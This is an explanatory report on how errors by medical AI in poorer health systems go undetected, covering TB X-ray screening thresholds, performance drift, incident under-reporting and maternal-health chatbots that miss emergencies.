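A missed case can still come to light if the patient returns and somebody connects the two visits. British breast screening shows how much a health service can learn from such follow-up. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's mammography AI on the scans of 115,973 women from 2015 and 2016. The AI's sensitivity was 91.3% when they counted only the cancers that the original screening had found, which are the only ones a programme without follow-up would know about. Sensitivity fell to 54.1% when they added the cancers that emerged over the next 39 months, either between screenings or at the next one. Some of those later tumours were probably invisible or absent on the first scan, so not all of the difference is error.

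Britain invites the women back every three years and keeps records that link the visits. *Deploying medical AI in low-resource settings* (Al-Ganad, Al-Shahdhi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 44 studies, describes health systems that still rely on paper or fragmented records. In such a system, if one clinic misses a diagnosis and another makes it a year later, the second clinic treats the patient as a new case. The first clinic hears nothing, as it would if the patient had been healthy, moved away or died.

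Missed tuberculosis can take longer to notice because many people with it feel well. *Computer-aided interpretation of chest radiography reveals the spectrum of tuberculosis* (2021) reports that in a survey in rural South Africa, 78.8% of the 99 confirmed cases had no symptoms and were sent for testing only because of the software's score. If their scores had been a little lower, they would have had no cough to bring them back. *PET–CT benchmarked detection and 5-year progression of asymptomatic tuberculosis* (2026) followed symptom-free people for five years, using detailed scans that few poor regions could afford. Of the 18 people diagnosed in that time, 14 had signs of active or inactive tuberculosis on their first scan.

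A programme can telephone patients instead of waiting for them to come back, as the researchers in the Kenyan trial did after three and fourteen days. A call at two weeks can show that a fever has not gone away, but it is far too early to show the outcome of a slow disease.

### When the machine, the patients or the software changes

Performance drift is a change in an AI system's accuracy after people start using it. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) measured a drop in Switzerland close to the one in the invented example. They ran one commercial AI program, with the same threshold throughout, on 22,673 past mammograms from three makes of machine. Its sensitivity was 90.5% on the Siemens and GE machines but 65.7% on the Philips machine, where its scores were much lower. Only 35 of the cancers came from the Philips machine,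 so the true sensitivity there could be anywhere from 48% to 81%. Lowering the threshold for that machine raised sensitivity to 77.1%. Blum and colleagues could measure these differences because two radiologists had already read every mammogram and a cancer registry recorded later diagnoses.

Even without that record, someone watching totals could have spotted the Swiss problem. The program flagged 23.5% of mammograms from Siemens machines, 22.7% from GE machines and only 5.0% from Philips machines. In the invented example, total flags fall only from 2,130 to 2,090 because the scores of healthy people do not change. A drop of 2% would be easy to miss. Totals therefore reveal drift that moves most people's scores, but they can miss drift that affects only people who are ill.

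A software update can have the same effect as a new machine. Codlin, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs*, compared two versions of tuberculosis-screening software on 2,708 Vietnamese X-rays. At the same threshold, the newer version flagged 36% more people for testing. Sensitivity rose from 90.4% to 96.4%, but specificity fell from 45.8% to 23.1%. Codlin and colleagues criticise developers for giving little guidance about such changes, and report that only tuberculosis programmes' own investigations have uncovered them.

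The error rate can also rise because the patients change, even if the software and equipment stay the same. In a Zambian study that Chen and colleagues cite, a tuberculosis program found 90% of cases among people without HIV and 82% among people with it. If a mobile X-ray team using the program moved to a district with more HIV, it would miss a larger share of cases.

Drift towards too many flags is easier to catch than drift towards too few. Excess flags create extra work for a laboratory or clinic, so somebody is likely to ask why, whereas too few reduce the workload and are less likely to prompt questions. When Kelly and colleagues ran Google's AI live but silently at two London screening services, it flagged 11.3% and 12.3% of women, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. They had set the threshold on scans from 2016 and corrected it after about two weeks. They also found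 that drift was hard to detect, even with human readers for comparison, because so few of the women had cancer that results varied widely from week to week.

### The same error at every site

Clinicians make different mistakes, and comparing their work can reveal those mistakes. In *Independent evaluation of 12 artificial intelligence solutions for the detection of tuberculosis* (Codlin, Dao and colleagues, 2021), two doctors read the same 1,032 X-rays, including 133 from patients with confirmed tuberculosis. The more experienced doctor read 6 of the 133 as normal, and the other read 24 as normal. A supervisor who compared the two would know whose work to check. If two clinics use the same software at the same threshold, they tend to miss the same kinds of patient, so neither stands out in a comparison.

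Shared errors also make a second opinion less useful. In the invented example, the software misses 30 of the 200 ill people with the old machine. A second reader with the same sensitivity but unrelated errors would miss only four or five of those 30 (15%). A second clinic using the same software could miss all 30 again. Real clinicians fall between these two cases, because some disease is hard for anyone to see on an X-ray.

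In a simulation using British screening data, Kelly and colleagues replaced the second human reader with the AI. The AI and one human found 231 cancers that two humans had missed, and missed 40 that the two humans had found. This suggests how much a reader that makes different errors can add, although some of the gain comes from the AI being more sensitive than the human readers.

Buying software from a second company may not bring the same variety. Of the seven best programs in the 2021 comparison, six were significantly less accurate for people who had had tuberculosis before. Old scars can look like active disease, so this weakness probably causes more false alarms than missed cases, and it does not prove that the programs miss the same patients. No study in this report has compared missed cases site by site across a whole country, so the argument that errors repeat rests more on how software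 works than on measured harm.

An error that a model repeats at every clinic is quicker to correct than one made by many clinicians, but someone has to discover it first. A clinic chain that learns its model misreads "FGC" can correct the instructions once for every clinic, whereas retraining a hundred clinicians takes months.

### Complaints that do not arrive

Patients could report errors if they knew that an AI had made the decision. Brown and Yamoah describe tuberculosis screening in Tanzania in which nobody tells patients that software has read their X-ray or how often it is wrong. Patients have no formal way to ask for a human check before staff send them home. In Ghana, people who describe their symptoms to a chatbot on a mobile phone may not realise that an AI is assessing them. A written complaint form adds another barrier for someone who cannot read, and an online form adds the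 cost of data. Brown and Yamoah infer these gaps from published accounts, not from interviews with patients. They note that no systematic study has examined how patients in the region understand such systems.

Missed cases are also hard to complain about, because a person whom the software wrongly clears has little reason to question the good news. A person whom it wrongly flags finds out when the follow-up test comes back negative.

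Health workers might report errors on a patient's behalf, but experience with medicines suggests that many errors would still go unreported. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2023), a Ghanaian study, cites an analysis of 37 studies in 12 countries in which a median of 94% of drug reactions went unreported, and a survey from the Accra region in which only 21% of physicians had reported any in 2011. AI errors may be reported even less often, because it is much harder to connect a missed diagnosis to a computer's score than a rash to a new tablet.

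India set up a national programme for reporting harm from medical devices in 2015. According to *Implementation of adverse event reporting for medical devices, India* (2019), health workers and others were at first largely unaware of it, and professionals needed assurance that reporting would not lead to legal trouble. The programme added training and, in 2018, a toll-free helpline.

### What device regulators and incident databases cover

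Coverage is more limited in African countries. *Medical device regulation and oversight in African countries*, a 2023 review, found that devices were inadequately monitored after sale and that most countries had limited capacity to test products in the field or recall faulty ones. Tanzania began to monitor device incidents only after it started regulating devices in 2014, according to *Strengthening regulation for medical products in Tanzania* (2024). Even a working system covers only what the regulator counts as a device, and Kenya's regulator had placed Penda's tool outside its remit.

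Even fewer places have rules specific to AI. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) found in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that, as of May 2026, only the European Union, California and New York had laws requiring reports of AI incidents, and New York's does not take effect until 2027. The two American laws apply only to a few leading developers and the most serious harms.

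Elsewhere, the main public records of AI incidents are databases that rely largely on news stories. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) counted incidents by country in one of them, AIAAIC, which held 905 incidents in May 2024. The United States accounted for 46.9%, the United Kingdom for 6.5% and China for 5.9%. India had 21 incidents and Canada 18, although India has about 35 times as many people. No African country was among those listed most often. In the AI Incident Database, the most common sources were American and British outlets such as The Guardian and The Verge, and four named people had submitted about half of the incidents. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) found that this database's reports came almost exclusively from English-language media, though Mengesha and colleagues note that some contributors now use translation software to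 search more widely.

Mengesha and colleagues list six steps between a harm and an entry in a database. Somebody must detect the harm, recognise an AI failure as the cause, make a record that survives and report the incident. The report must then be picked up for the database and judged to fall within its scope. If half of the incidents that reached each step got through it, only one in 64 would appear in the database. When software misses a tuberculosis case at a mobile X-ray site where no person reads the images, the incident fails at the first step because nobody detects the harm.

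Slow harms go unrecorded for the same reason. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) analysed 1,331 incidents involving children from three databases, and warns that gradual harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce an event that anyone reports. It could not break down the incidents by country because its researchers had not recorded where they happened. When the evidence is too weak for even a rough estimate of harm, Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate rather than treating missing data as an absence of harm. By that rule, the shortage of African entries is not evidence that AI does less harm in Africa.

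## What happens when a phone service answers health questions by itself?

Health services in several poorer countries now answer patients' questions by text message or WhatsApp, often without a clinician reading the answer first. The most dangerous mistake is to treat an emergency as routine. If the service tells a pregnant woman that her swollen legs are normal, she may stay at home with pre-eclampsia, which can kill her. Whether and how soon anyone catches the mistake depends on how many staff the service has.

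*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) shows what full human oversight takes. In Boston, 100 patients described their symptoms to AMIE, a Google chatbot built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, before an urgent care appointment. A doctor watched every chat live, could stop it, and went over any errors with the patient straight afterwards. No doctor had to stop a chat, but with only 100 patients, the true rate of chats that need stopping could still be as high as about 3%. The study also excluded the people whom phone services in Africa and India exist to reach: those who needed emergency care, were pregnant, did not have English as a first language or had only a mobile phone to chat on.

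Noora Health, an Indian non-profit, runs a much larger service in which a person handles every question. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) describes how its nurses answer more than 50,000 medical questions a month on WhatsApp, mostly about pregnancy and newborns. The AI flags messages that look like emergencies but does not reply to anyone. Nurses can add flags it missed and remove ones it got wrong. If the AI misses an emergency, the error lasts until a nurse reaches that message.

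### PROMPTS: from 100 questions a day to 15,000

PROMPTS, a free text service run by the Kenyan non-profit Jacaranda Health, began as a checklist that community health workers went through with women after they gave birth. Home visits took too many staff, according to *The role of the community of purpose in maternal mHealth interventions*, so Jacaranda turned the checklist into text messages. According to NPR's *Can an AI chatbot save lives by answering texts about pregnancy?* (2026), mothers also began replying to Jacaranda's appointment reminders with questions, such as whether avocados were safe and whether headaches were normal, and nurses answered them one by one. Jay Patel, Jacaranda's director of technology, recalls that the service received fewer than 100 questions a day when he joined. It now receives 15,000 a day and has an estimated 700,000 users a year.

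Software flags about 7% of messages as possibly urgent. These skip the AI and go into a separate queue, where a nurse can read the mother's earlier questions and phone her. The AI answers common questions itself. Eighteen nurses handle the urgent queue, audit answers and monitor the system around the clock.

Seven percent of 15,000 is about 1,050 urgent messages a day. If each nurse works 40 hours a week, 18 nurses provide about 103 hours a day, enough to keep four on duty at any time. They have just under six minutes for each urgent message if they do nothing else. If they read all 15,000 messages, they would have 25 seconds for each. Giving each message three minutes would take about 130 nurses.

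The service, which sends reminders as well as answers, costs about $2.50 per mother, according to *Jacaranda Health*, a September 2025 profile by the Mulago Foundation, one of its funders. Jacaranda was aiming for $1.50 in 2026. Kenyan counties pay a tenth of the cost and donors pay the rest. Users average about eight questions a year. If a clinical officer spent three minutes on each, at the earlier estimate of 8 cents a minute, that would add about $1.90 per mother.

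Javaid Iqbal Sofi, an AI policy researcher, asked in comments to NPR whether someone would catch an urgent message that the software mistook for a routine one, and how quickly. A 2023 paper by Zhang, Guo and colleagues, *A Continual Pre-training Approach to Tele-Triaging Pregnant Women in Kenya*, partly answers this for an earlier version of the software, which went live in June 2022. They trained a model to sort each text into one of 58 topics, such as bleeding or back pain. Experts had given each topic a risk score so that the helpdesk could handle the riskiest messages first. In a two-week field test, when the model was more than 75% confident of the topic, the system sent the mother a fixed reply that clinicians had vetted, then asked whether it had answered her question. The system closed the case if she said "Yes" and alerted the helpdesk if she said anything else or didn't reply.

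The mother was therefore the first person to review an automatic answer. This works when the reply is plainly off the point, but it works badly when a woman with a dangerous symptom gets a calm, relevant reply about headaches in pregnancy and texts back "Yes". Brodeur and colleagues cite evidence that patients cannot always tell whether medical advice is adequate.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the model on about 21,500 messages, many of which mixed English and Swahili. It chose the right topic for 77.5% of them, compared with 59.8% for the system it replaced, which translated everything into English first. This figure doesn't measure how many urgent messages the model caught, because it counts every error equally. Filing a message about a baby's breathing under fever may do no harm, since both topics could be urgent, but filing it under breastfeeding could be fatal. The paper reports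 that 78% of the messages filed under "bleeding" belonged there, but it doesn't give the share of bleeding messages that the model filed elsewhere, which is the number that matters for safety.

Jacaranda has since moved to a model based on Gemma, Google's family of open models, according to MIT Solve's *PROMPTS*. Jacaranda does not appear to have published a rate of missed urgent messages for either version. If the current model caught nine urgent messages in ten, and half the messages it flagged were truly urgent, it would miss about 58 urgent messages a day among the nearly 14,000 it treated as routine, or one in 240. A nurse who audited 100 routine answers would have about a two-in-three chance of finding none of the missed urgent messages.

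### Services with less human cover

MATRI, a WhatsApp assistant for pregnant women in India, handles urgent messages with text that experts wrote in advance (Jha, Jain and colleagues, *MATRI*, 2026). The software works out how far along the pregnancy is, then checks the message for danger signs. If it finds any, it sends the woman a template telling her to seek care. Otherwise a language model writes an answer from vetted guidelines, and a second check can replace that answer with a template if the answer suggests a risk. In tests, the second check triggered 160 of the system's 263 escalations, so a service with only the first check would have missed far more urgent messages. The system can send a template at any hour without a nurse, but it cannot phone a woman who does not reply.

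DawaMom, a chatbot for pregnant women and mothers in Zimbabwe, relies on content vetted in advance. The Zambian startup DawaHealth built it in 2024, and it has had more than 20,000 users, according to allAfrica's *Zimbabwe* (2026), a Radio France Internationale report. The chatbot answers questions on WhatsApp using only a database of official guidelines and medical teaching material. More than 25 health workers translated and validated that material in Shona, Ndebele and Tonga. DawaMom also connects women with licensed health workers, but personal monitoring and home visits require a subscription. If the free chatbot gives a wrong answer, the user may be the only person who sees it.

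A vetted database makes invented facts less likely, but the software still has to find the right passages. Jha and colleagues tested MATRI's search with 100 questions that each needed several passages from the guidelines, six or seven on average. With the configuration they chose, the top ten results contained only 43% of the passages needed. An answer can therefore be accurate but leave out when to go to hospital.

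Brown and Yamoah report that several major mobile network operators and health platforms in Ghana offer chatbots that ask about symptoms and return a recommendation, a risk category or a referral. No clinician has to review these replies, and some users rely mainly on them to decide whether to seek care. If a chatbot wrongly reassures someone, no one is there to correct the mistake until the illness gets worse. The evidence is thin, since their account relies on a 2022 source and names no operator, and no error rate for these services appears to be public.

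Babylon Health's service in Rwanda had more human oversight than any of these three, because patients spoke by phone to nurses and doctors, who could notice a mistake during the call. The service ended in 2023, when the British company collapsed financially.

### How often do these systems miss an emergency?

Judging urgency from a text message is harder than judging it in person. The World Health Organization's 2005 manual for sorting sick children tells staff to examine the child and look for signs of serious illness. *KinyaMed* (2026), a study of medical data in Kinyarwanda, found no mention of phones, text messages or remote care in the manual's 83 pages. Protocols exist for nurses who assess patients by phone, but those nurses can ask follow-up questions. Jagga and colleagues report that their nurses ask for missing details but their software does not, which they list as a limitation.

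Researchers have tested several systems on emergencies. Jagga and colleagues used 427 real messages in seven languages, which clinicians had labelled, to compare Noora's first system with a second one, both running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the first, a language model was given a list of danger signs and decided whether a message described an emergency. In the second, the model only picks out symptoms, and rules written by clinicians decide whether they amount to an emergency. Jha and colleagues tested MATRI on 150 invented patients in English, Hindi and Assamese. *Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025) tested general-purpose models on 3,153 real messages from an Indian maternal health service, in English, Nepali and five Indian languages. The four best models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3-80B.

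The most widely reported test was of ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI released to a small group of users in January 2026. Pye (2026), in *ChatGPT Health fails to escalate half of medical emergencies, research finds*, describes the test as the first independent evaluation of the product. The test used written cases, and the chatbot under-rated 52% of the emergencies (iatroX, *ChatGPT Health Under-Triaged 52% of Emergencies*), including diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.

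| System | Test material | Emergencies not recognised as such |
|---|---|---|
| Noora, first system | Real messages, seven languages | 44% |
| Noora, clinicians' rules | The same messages | 19% |
| MATRI | Invented patients, three languages | 11% |
| Four general models, local script | Real messages | 33% |
| Four general models, Latin letters | Real messages | 35% |
| ChatGPT Health | Written cases | 52% |

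The tests count errors differently, so these rates can't be used to rank the services. For MATRI's 11%, any advice to seek care counts as a success, even advice to see someone that day in an immediate emergency. If those cases also count as errors, about 13% of the immediate emergencies got advice that was not urgent enough. Most of the messages that MATRI missed outright needed same-day care, and only four were immediate emergencies, one in Hindi and three in Assamese. The test cases also came from the project's own partners, and invented patients may describe their symptoms more clearly than real ones do.

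Jha and colleagues have much less evidence about missed emergencies in real messages. Of 781 questions from users, 17 triggered a template, and experts reviewed all 17 and agreed with 15. Clinicians reviewed 59 of the answers to the other 764. Verification was again partial, and if one unflagged message in a hundred were an emergency, a sample of 59 would more likely than not contain none.

The four general models classified between 15% and 21% of emergencies as non-urgent, depending on the script, and another 12% to 19% as having too little information to decide. A service can still catch the emergencies in the second group if it asks a follow-up question or passes the message to a nurse, but it misses them if it replies with general advice instead.

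Many Indians type their languages in Latin letters, so Khullar and colleagues measured the effect of script. In their sample, more than 80% of the Hindi messages were in Latin letters. Models performed worse overall on messages typed this way, by as much as 24 points for some models in Nepali, and converting the messages back to the local script recovered most of the loss. But the models recognised only 68% of emergencies even in English, so language explains little of the failure to spot them.

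Noora's results suggest another cause. When Jagga and colleagues replaced the original model's list of danger signs with the clinicians' rules, and changed nothing else, it caught 84% of emergencies instead of 56%. The model had been using its own criteria for an emergency, which differed from the protocol that local clinicians follow. The rules can also have gaps. The new system missed a pregnant woman with a blood pressure reading of 167 because the relevant rule applied only to women already registered as high-risk. Clinicians can widen a rule like that themselves, and they have added 48 rules since the system went live in June 2026.

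What counts as an emergency is also partly a matter of judgement. The two clinicians who labelled Noora's messages agreed on 83% of them. Nurses' corrections are even less certain. On the test messages, 38% of the new system's flags were false alarms, but in live use nurses marked only 17.8% of flags that way. Emergencies made up a third of the test messages and are probably rarer in live use, which should have made false alarms a larger share of flags there. Busy nurses may be leaving wrong flags uncorrected. Noora's report that missed emergencies did not increase is based on the same nurses' corrections, and the organisation is now setting up checks on their accuracy.

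There is less evidence for African languages. The PROMPTS test measured topics, and the services in Ghana and Zimbabwe have no comparable published tests. Results from India may not apply to Shona or Twi, since models' training data contains far more Hindi.

ChatGPT Health's advice was also more accurate when a case included vital signs or laboratory results, according to UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, but a woman texting from a basic phone will rarely have either. Its advice became less urgent when a relative in the case played the symptoms down, for example by calling them a stomach bug. iatroX reports an odds ratio of 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6), which is clear evidence of an effect but leaves its size uncertain. Noora's messages often come from relatives, who may do the same. The study tested the product in its first weeks, and newer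 models may do better.

### From the answer to the clinic

Even a correct answer helps only if the woman understands it and can get to care. *Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women* (Vatsa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of PROMPTS that looked at these later steps. The trial followed 6,139 pregnant women from 40 health facilities between November 2021 and August 2022. At half the facilities, the study's own interviewers invited women to join PROMPTS, and about 85% of those invited did. At the time, the software answered roughly 86% of messages automatically.

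Women at those facilities knew slightly more about pregnancy and newborn care, by 0.08 standard deviations, and made similarly small improvements in preparing for birth and attending routine visits. Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Impact of a Digital Health Platform on Maternal and Newborn Care* reports that women learned more about danger signs in pregnancy, but not about those after birth or in the baby. A mother who does not recognise a danger sign in her newborn may never send the message that the software is supposed to flag.

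Vatsa and colleagues found no significant effect on whether women sought care for danger signs (95% confidence interval −0.01 to 0.08 standard deviations), though a small benefit is possible. This was the weakest result, and the one closest to emergency triage. Most of the trial took place before the 2022 model went live, and all the outcomes came from women's reports of their own behaviour in phone surveys.

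Jacaranda's own figures look much better. Helpdesk staff call mothers within an hour if their messages are flagged, and 85% of the mothers identified go to hospital, according to Medical Xpress' *New AI tool helps provide better care to pregnant women in Kenya* (2023). But that figure has no comparison group, and a woman who is bleeding might well have gone to hospital even if nobody had called her. It also leaves out women whose urgent messages the software did not flag. If PROMPTS caught 81% of emergencies, as Noora's new system did in testing, and 85% of those women went to hospital, about 69% of the women who texted about an emergency would be flagged and go to hospital.

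Some women need transport more than advice. Jacaranda Health's *Faith's Story* describes how an ambulance dispatch service took a pregnant woman in Kakamega County from her home to hospital. A chatbot that only tells a woman to go to hospital leaves her to find and pay for the journey. Smisha Agarwal, a digital health researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that such services work best where the health system already functions. About 6,000 women die in Kenya each year from causes related to pregnancy or childbirth. Delays in seeking care play a part in almost a third of those deaths, and faster advice can do little about the others.

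No study has yet shown that any of these services saves lives. Noora plans a randomised trial of its whole WhatsApp service. In MATRI's pilot, users sent 1.57 times as many substantive messages as users of an older system, but this is a measure of engagement rather than health. No health outcomes appear to have been published for DawaMom or the Ghanaian chatbots. Even the Mulago Foundation, which funds Jacaranda, says Jacaranda needs to make a stronger case on mortality.

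The PROMPTS trial was too small to detect the 10% fall in mortality that Jacaranda aims for. At the Kenyan death rates that Zhang and colleagues and the Mulago Foundation give, each half of the trial would have had about 11 maternal deaths and 60 newborn deaths. A 10% fall would have meant one fewer maternal death and six fewer newborn deaths, too few to distinguish from chance. Detecting a 10% fall in newborn deaths would take roughly 146,000 women, and more if the trial assigned whole clinics rather than individual women. PROMPTS, with 700,000 users a year, is one of the few services that could enrol that many.

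## What happens when software sorts patients and no specialist reads the scan?

Unlike a phone service, which relies only on the patient's words, screening software analyses an X-ray or a photograph of the eye. In tuberculosis programmes, patients usually have a laboratory test before starting treatment. This test can catch some of the errors a radiologist would have caught, but only among people the software flags.

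### From X-ray to sputum test

At a mobile clinic, a health worker asks about symptoms such as cough and night sweats, then takes a digital chest X-ray. Software scores the image, usually from 0 to 100 or from 0 to 1, with higher scores for changes that look more like tuberculosis. If the score reaches the programme's threshold, staff ask the person to cough up sputum, and a laboratory tests it for the bacterium. People with lower scores go home without this test, though many programmes also test those who have symptoms.

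*Computer-aided interpretation of chest radiography reveals the spectrum of tuberculosis* describes a survey in rural KwaZulu-Natal that carried its X-ray machine on a solar-powered truck. The software, CAD4TB version 5, outlined the lungs, analysed their shape and symmetry, and returned a score within a minute, so staff without clinical training could direct people using the score alone. Version 6 uses deep neural networks, which learn patterns from example X-rays. The maker had not published which kinds of patients those examples came from.

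Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, report on 52,835 people screened for tuberculosis in Uganda with a program called qXR. Only 24% of those who scored 0.9 or higher and took the sputum test tested positive, so a score should not be read as the chance that a person has tuberculosis.

Because the score has no fixed meaning, each programme has to choose a threshold. It can test everyone in a pilot and find the score that 90% of confirmed cases reach. It can adjust the threshold until referrals match what the laboratory can handle, as the Manila project did. Or it can keep the manufacturer's setting, which takes no work.

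### What the World Health Organization recommended

In 2021 the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended that programmes may use such software "in place of human readers" for people aged 15 and over. The recommendation is conditional, so programmes need not follow it, and WHO (2021) rated the evidence as low-certainty.

That evidence came from three independent evaluations of three products, according to WHO's *Summary of the evidence and rationale*. The evaluators set each program's threshold so that it caught 90% of confirmed cases, then compared its specificity with that of human readers. Specificity varied widely from place to place for both, and the ranges overlapped so much that WHO's experts saw little difference. They suspected that human readers do worse in routine practice than they did in the evaluations, because in many clinics a general practitioner with no training in radiology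 reads the X-ray.

This is a good argument for the software where the alternative is an untrained reader or no reader at all. But it applies to software that catches 90% of cases, and a programme is free to buy the same product and choose a threshold that catches far fewer.

In draft requirements for manufacturers, WHO (2024) assumes that a trained radiographer still takes the X-ray and checks its quality, and that the software replaces only the radiologist's decision. The draft excludes products that only assist a human reader.

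WHO (2025) kept the 2021 recommendation in a later guideline. It also approved six products in June 2025 after independent testing, according to the announcement reprinted in EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025). WHO still does not recommend the software for children under 15, and anyone who screens positive needs a confirmatory test before treatment.

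When software replaces the radiologist, other diseases can also go unnoticed. WHO's experts noted that they had no data on how well the software distinguishes tuberculosis from other lung conditions. In KwaZulu-Natal, the radiologist saw abnormal lungs in 1,751 of the 9,643 people who had no evidence of active tuberculosis. He had been told to call an X-ray abnormal when in doubt, and many of these findings were probably harmless, but a tuberculosis score would not show which ones were serious.

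### How a good program can miss a third of cases

In one of the first African tests of CAD4TB, in Tanzania, Breuninger, van Ginneken and colleagues found an area under the curve of 0.84 (*Diagnostic Accuracy of Computer-Aided Detection of Pulmonary Tuberculosis in Chest Radiographs*, 2014). This is the probability that the software scores a randomly chosen person with the disease higher than a randomly chosen person without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect program gives 1. Brown and Yamoah cite this figure, along with a study at three Zambian health facilities between 2021 and 2023 in which cloud-based software matched radiologists.

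CAD4TB's low score on this measure helps explain why WHO excludes children. It scored 0.58 on X-rays of South African children under 13, according to *Optimising computer aided detection to identify intra-thoracic tuberculosis on chest x-ray*. Retraining it on children's X-rays raised the score to 0.72.

But the area under the curve does not depend on the threshold, so it cannot show how many patients a programme will miss. The KwaZulu-Natal team started its pilot with a threshold of 60, because studies of patients in clinics suggested that this would catch more than 80% of cases. Among the first 1,090 people, the radiologist later judged 198 X-rays abnormal, but the software had flagged only 54 of them. Staff had sent 131 people home without the sputum test they should have had. The team tried to trace them and collected sputum from 109, but could not reach the other 22.

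The team then lowered the threshold to 25. Across the whole survey of 9,914 people, about 60% qualified for a sputum test. A third of the 99 confirmed cases had scores below 60.

The pilot's error was discovered because a radiologist with more than 35 years of experience read every X-ray within a week. A programme that buys the software because it has no radiologist would have kept the threshold at 60. The radiologist also made mistakes, calling 19 of the 99 confirmed cases normal. Fifteen of those 19 people had no symptoms, so they were diagnosed only because the software's threshold was low.

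Scott, Perumal and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical evaluation of computer-aided digital x-ray detection of pulmonary tuberculosis*, measured the effect of the threshold more fully. They pooled X-rays from five South African community studies, 501 from people with tuberculosis and 938 from people without it, and scored them with version 7 of CAD4TB. The area under the curve was 0.83, almost the same as in Tanzania a decade earlier. At the manufacturer's threshold of 50, the software caught 62% of cases, with a specificity of 90%. Catching 90% of cases required lowering the threshold to 5, which reduced specificity to 45%. No threshold met WHO's target of at least 90% sensitivity with 70% specificity.

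Expert readers did no better than the software. When they flagged any abnormality, they caught 86% of cases with a specificity of 50%, while the software had a specificity of 54% at a similar sensitivity. The software's poor result at a threshold of 50 therefore reflects a bad choice of cutoff more than a flaw in the program.

### A laboratory that corrects only one kind of error

Scott and colleagues also modelled a programme that screens 10,000 people, 100 of them with tuberculosis, and gives the sputum test only to those who score above the threshold. In the table, the software's sensitivity at each threshold determines how many of the missed cases are missed by the software and how many by the laboratory.

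| Who takes the sputum test | Tests | Healthy people wrongly diagnosed | Ill people the software misses | Ill people the laboratory misses | Cases found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10,000 | 198 | 0 | 35 | 65 |
| Scores above 5 | 5,545 | 109 | 10 | 31 | 59 |
| Scores above 24 | 2,987 | 58 | 24 | 26 | 50 |
| Scores above 50 | 1,082 | 20 | 38 | 22 | 40 |

At a threshold of 5, the software flags 5,455 healthy people, and the laboratory clears 98% of them. But the laboratory can't catch the cases the software misses, because the ten ill people who score below the threshold are never sent there. The sputum test also fails to detect 31 ill people who do reach the laboratory.

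Some flagged people never get a result. In KwaZulu-Natal, 1,112 people could not produce sputum at the camp. WHO now accepts tongue swabs when sputum can't be obtained, but advises against using them otherwise because they detect fewer cases than sputum samples do.

Testing everyone above a threshold of 5 costs $3,745 for each case found and treated, compared with $2,207 at a threshold of 50. A manager who looked only at cost per case would choose 50 and find 19 fewer patients. The lower threshold costs about $131,000 more in total, or roughly $6,900 for each additional patient. Whether that is worth paying depends largely on how many other people an untreated patient infects, which the model leaves out.

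The patients the software misses may be less infectious than those it finds. Among a smaller group who had extra tests, Scott and colleagues judged 44 people probably infectious. The software flagged all 44 at a threshold of 5 and 41 at a threshold of 17. But the researchers counted a cavity visible on the X-ray as one sign of infectiousness, which made those patients easier for the software to spot. The result also provides little evidence about a threshold as high as 50.

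Small differences per 10,000 people add up in a national programme. A South African programme using AI-assisted X-rays had screened more than 450,000 people through 33 mobile clinics by December 2024, according to Stop TB Partnership figures in allAfrica's *Smarter Healthcare, Unequal Outcomes?* (2026). If 1% of them had tuberculosis, a threshold of 50 would have found about 850 fewer cases than a threshold of 5. The published figures do not include the programme's threshold.

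### Why a threshold does not travel

A threshold that works with one product can miss many cases with another. In *Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey*, Qin, Van der Walt and colleagues (2024) ran twelve commercial products on the same 774 South African X-rays, 258 of them from people with tuberculosis. Some manufacturers recommend a threshold of 0.5, the middle of the scale. The typical patient with tuberculosis scored 0.95 on JF CXR-2 but 0.45 on XrayAME. At a threshold of 0.5, XrayAME would miss more than half of the cases, while JF CXR-2 would catch at least three-quarters.

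The same software can need different thresholds in different places. Scott and colleagues needed a threshold of 5 to catch 90% of cases with CAD4TB version 7, whereas a study they cite from neighbouring Lesotho reached 90% with a threshold of 9. An earlier South African study suggested 20 for the same version, but it used a radiologist's opinion as the standard instead of a laboratory test, and software that matches a radiologist's readings will miss some of the same cases.

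The evidence on HIV is mixed. Scott and colleagues found an area under the curve of 0.76 for people with HIV and 0.85 for people without it. It was 0.77 for people with a history of tuberculosis and 0.84 for the rest. Qin and colleagues found that products generally did worst in these two groups and in older people. The two studies share researchers and probably some patients, so they are not fully independent. The KwaZulu-Natal survey found no clear difference by HIV status, but only 41 of its confirmed cases had HIV, too few to rule one out. About 82% of its participants with HIV were on treatment, and the researchers suggest that recovering immune systems may have made their X-rays look more typical.

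A programme could set different thresholds for different groups. In Uganda, Sung and colleagues estimated the score at which 2% of people would test positive. It was 0.47 for men under 40 and 0.89 for women aged 40 and over, partly because men were four times as likely to have tuberculosis. Separate thresholds by age and sex raised sensitivity from 75.0% to 76.9% with no more false alarms. The gain is small, but age and sex are easy to record, whereas a threshold for people with HIV requires staff to know who has it.

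Even the overall sensitivity in Uganda is uncertain, because staff did not ask for sputum from the 83% of people who scored below 0.1. If one in a thousand of them had tuberculosis, the manufacturer's threshold of 0.5 would catch 79% of cases. If three in a thousand had it, the national average, it would catch only 66%.

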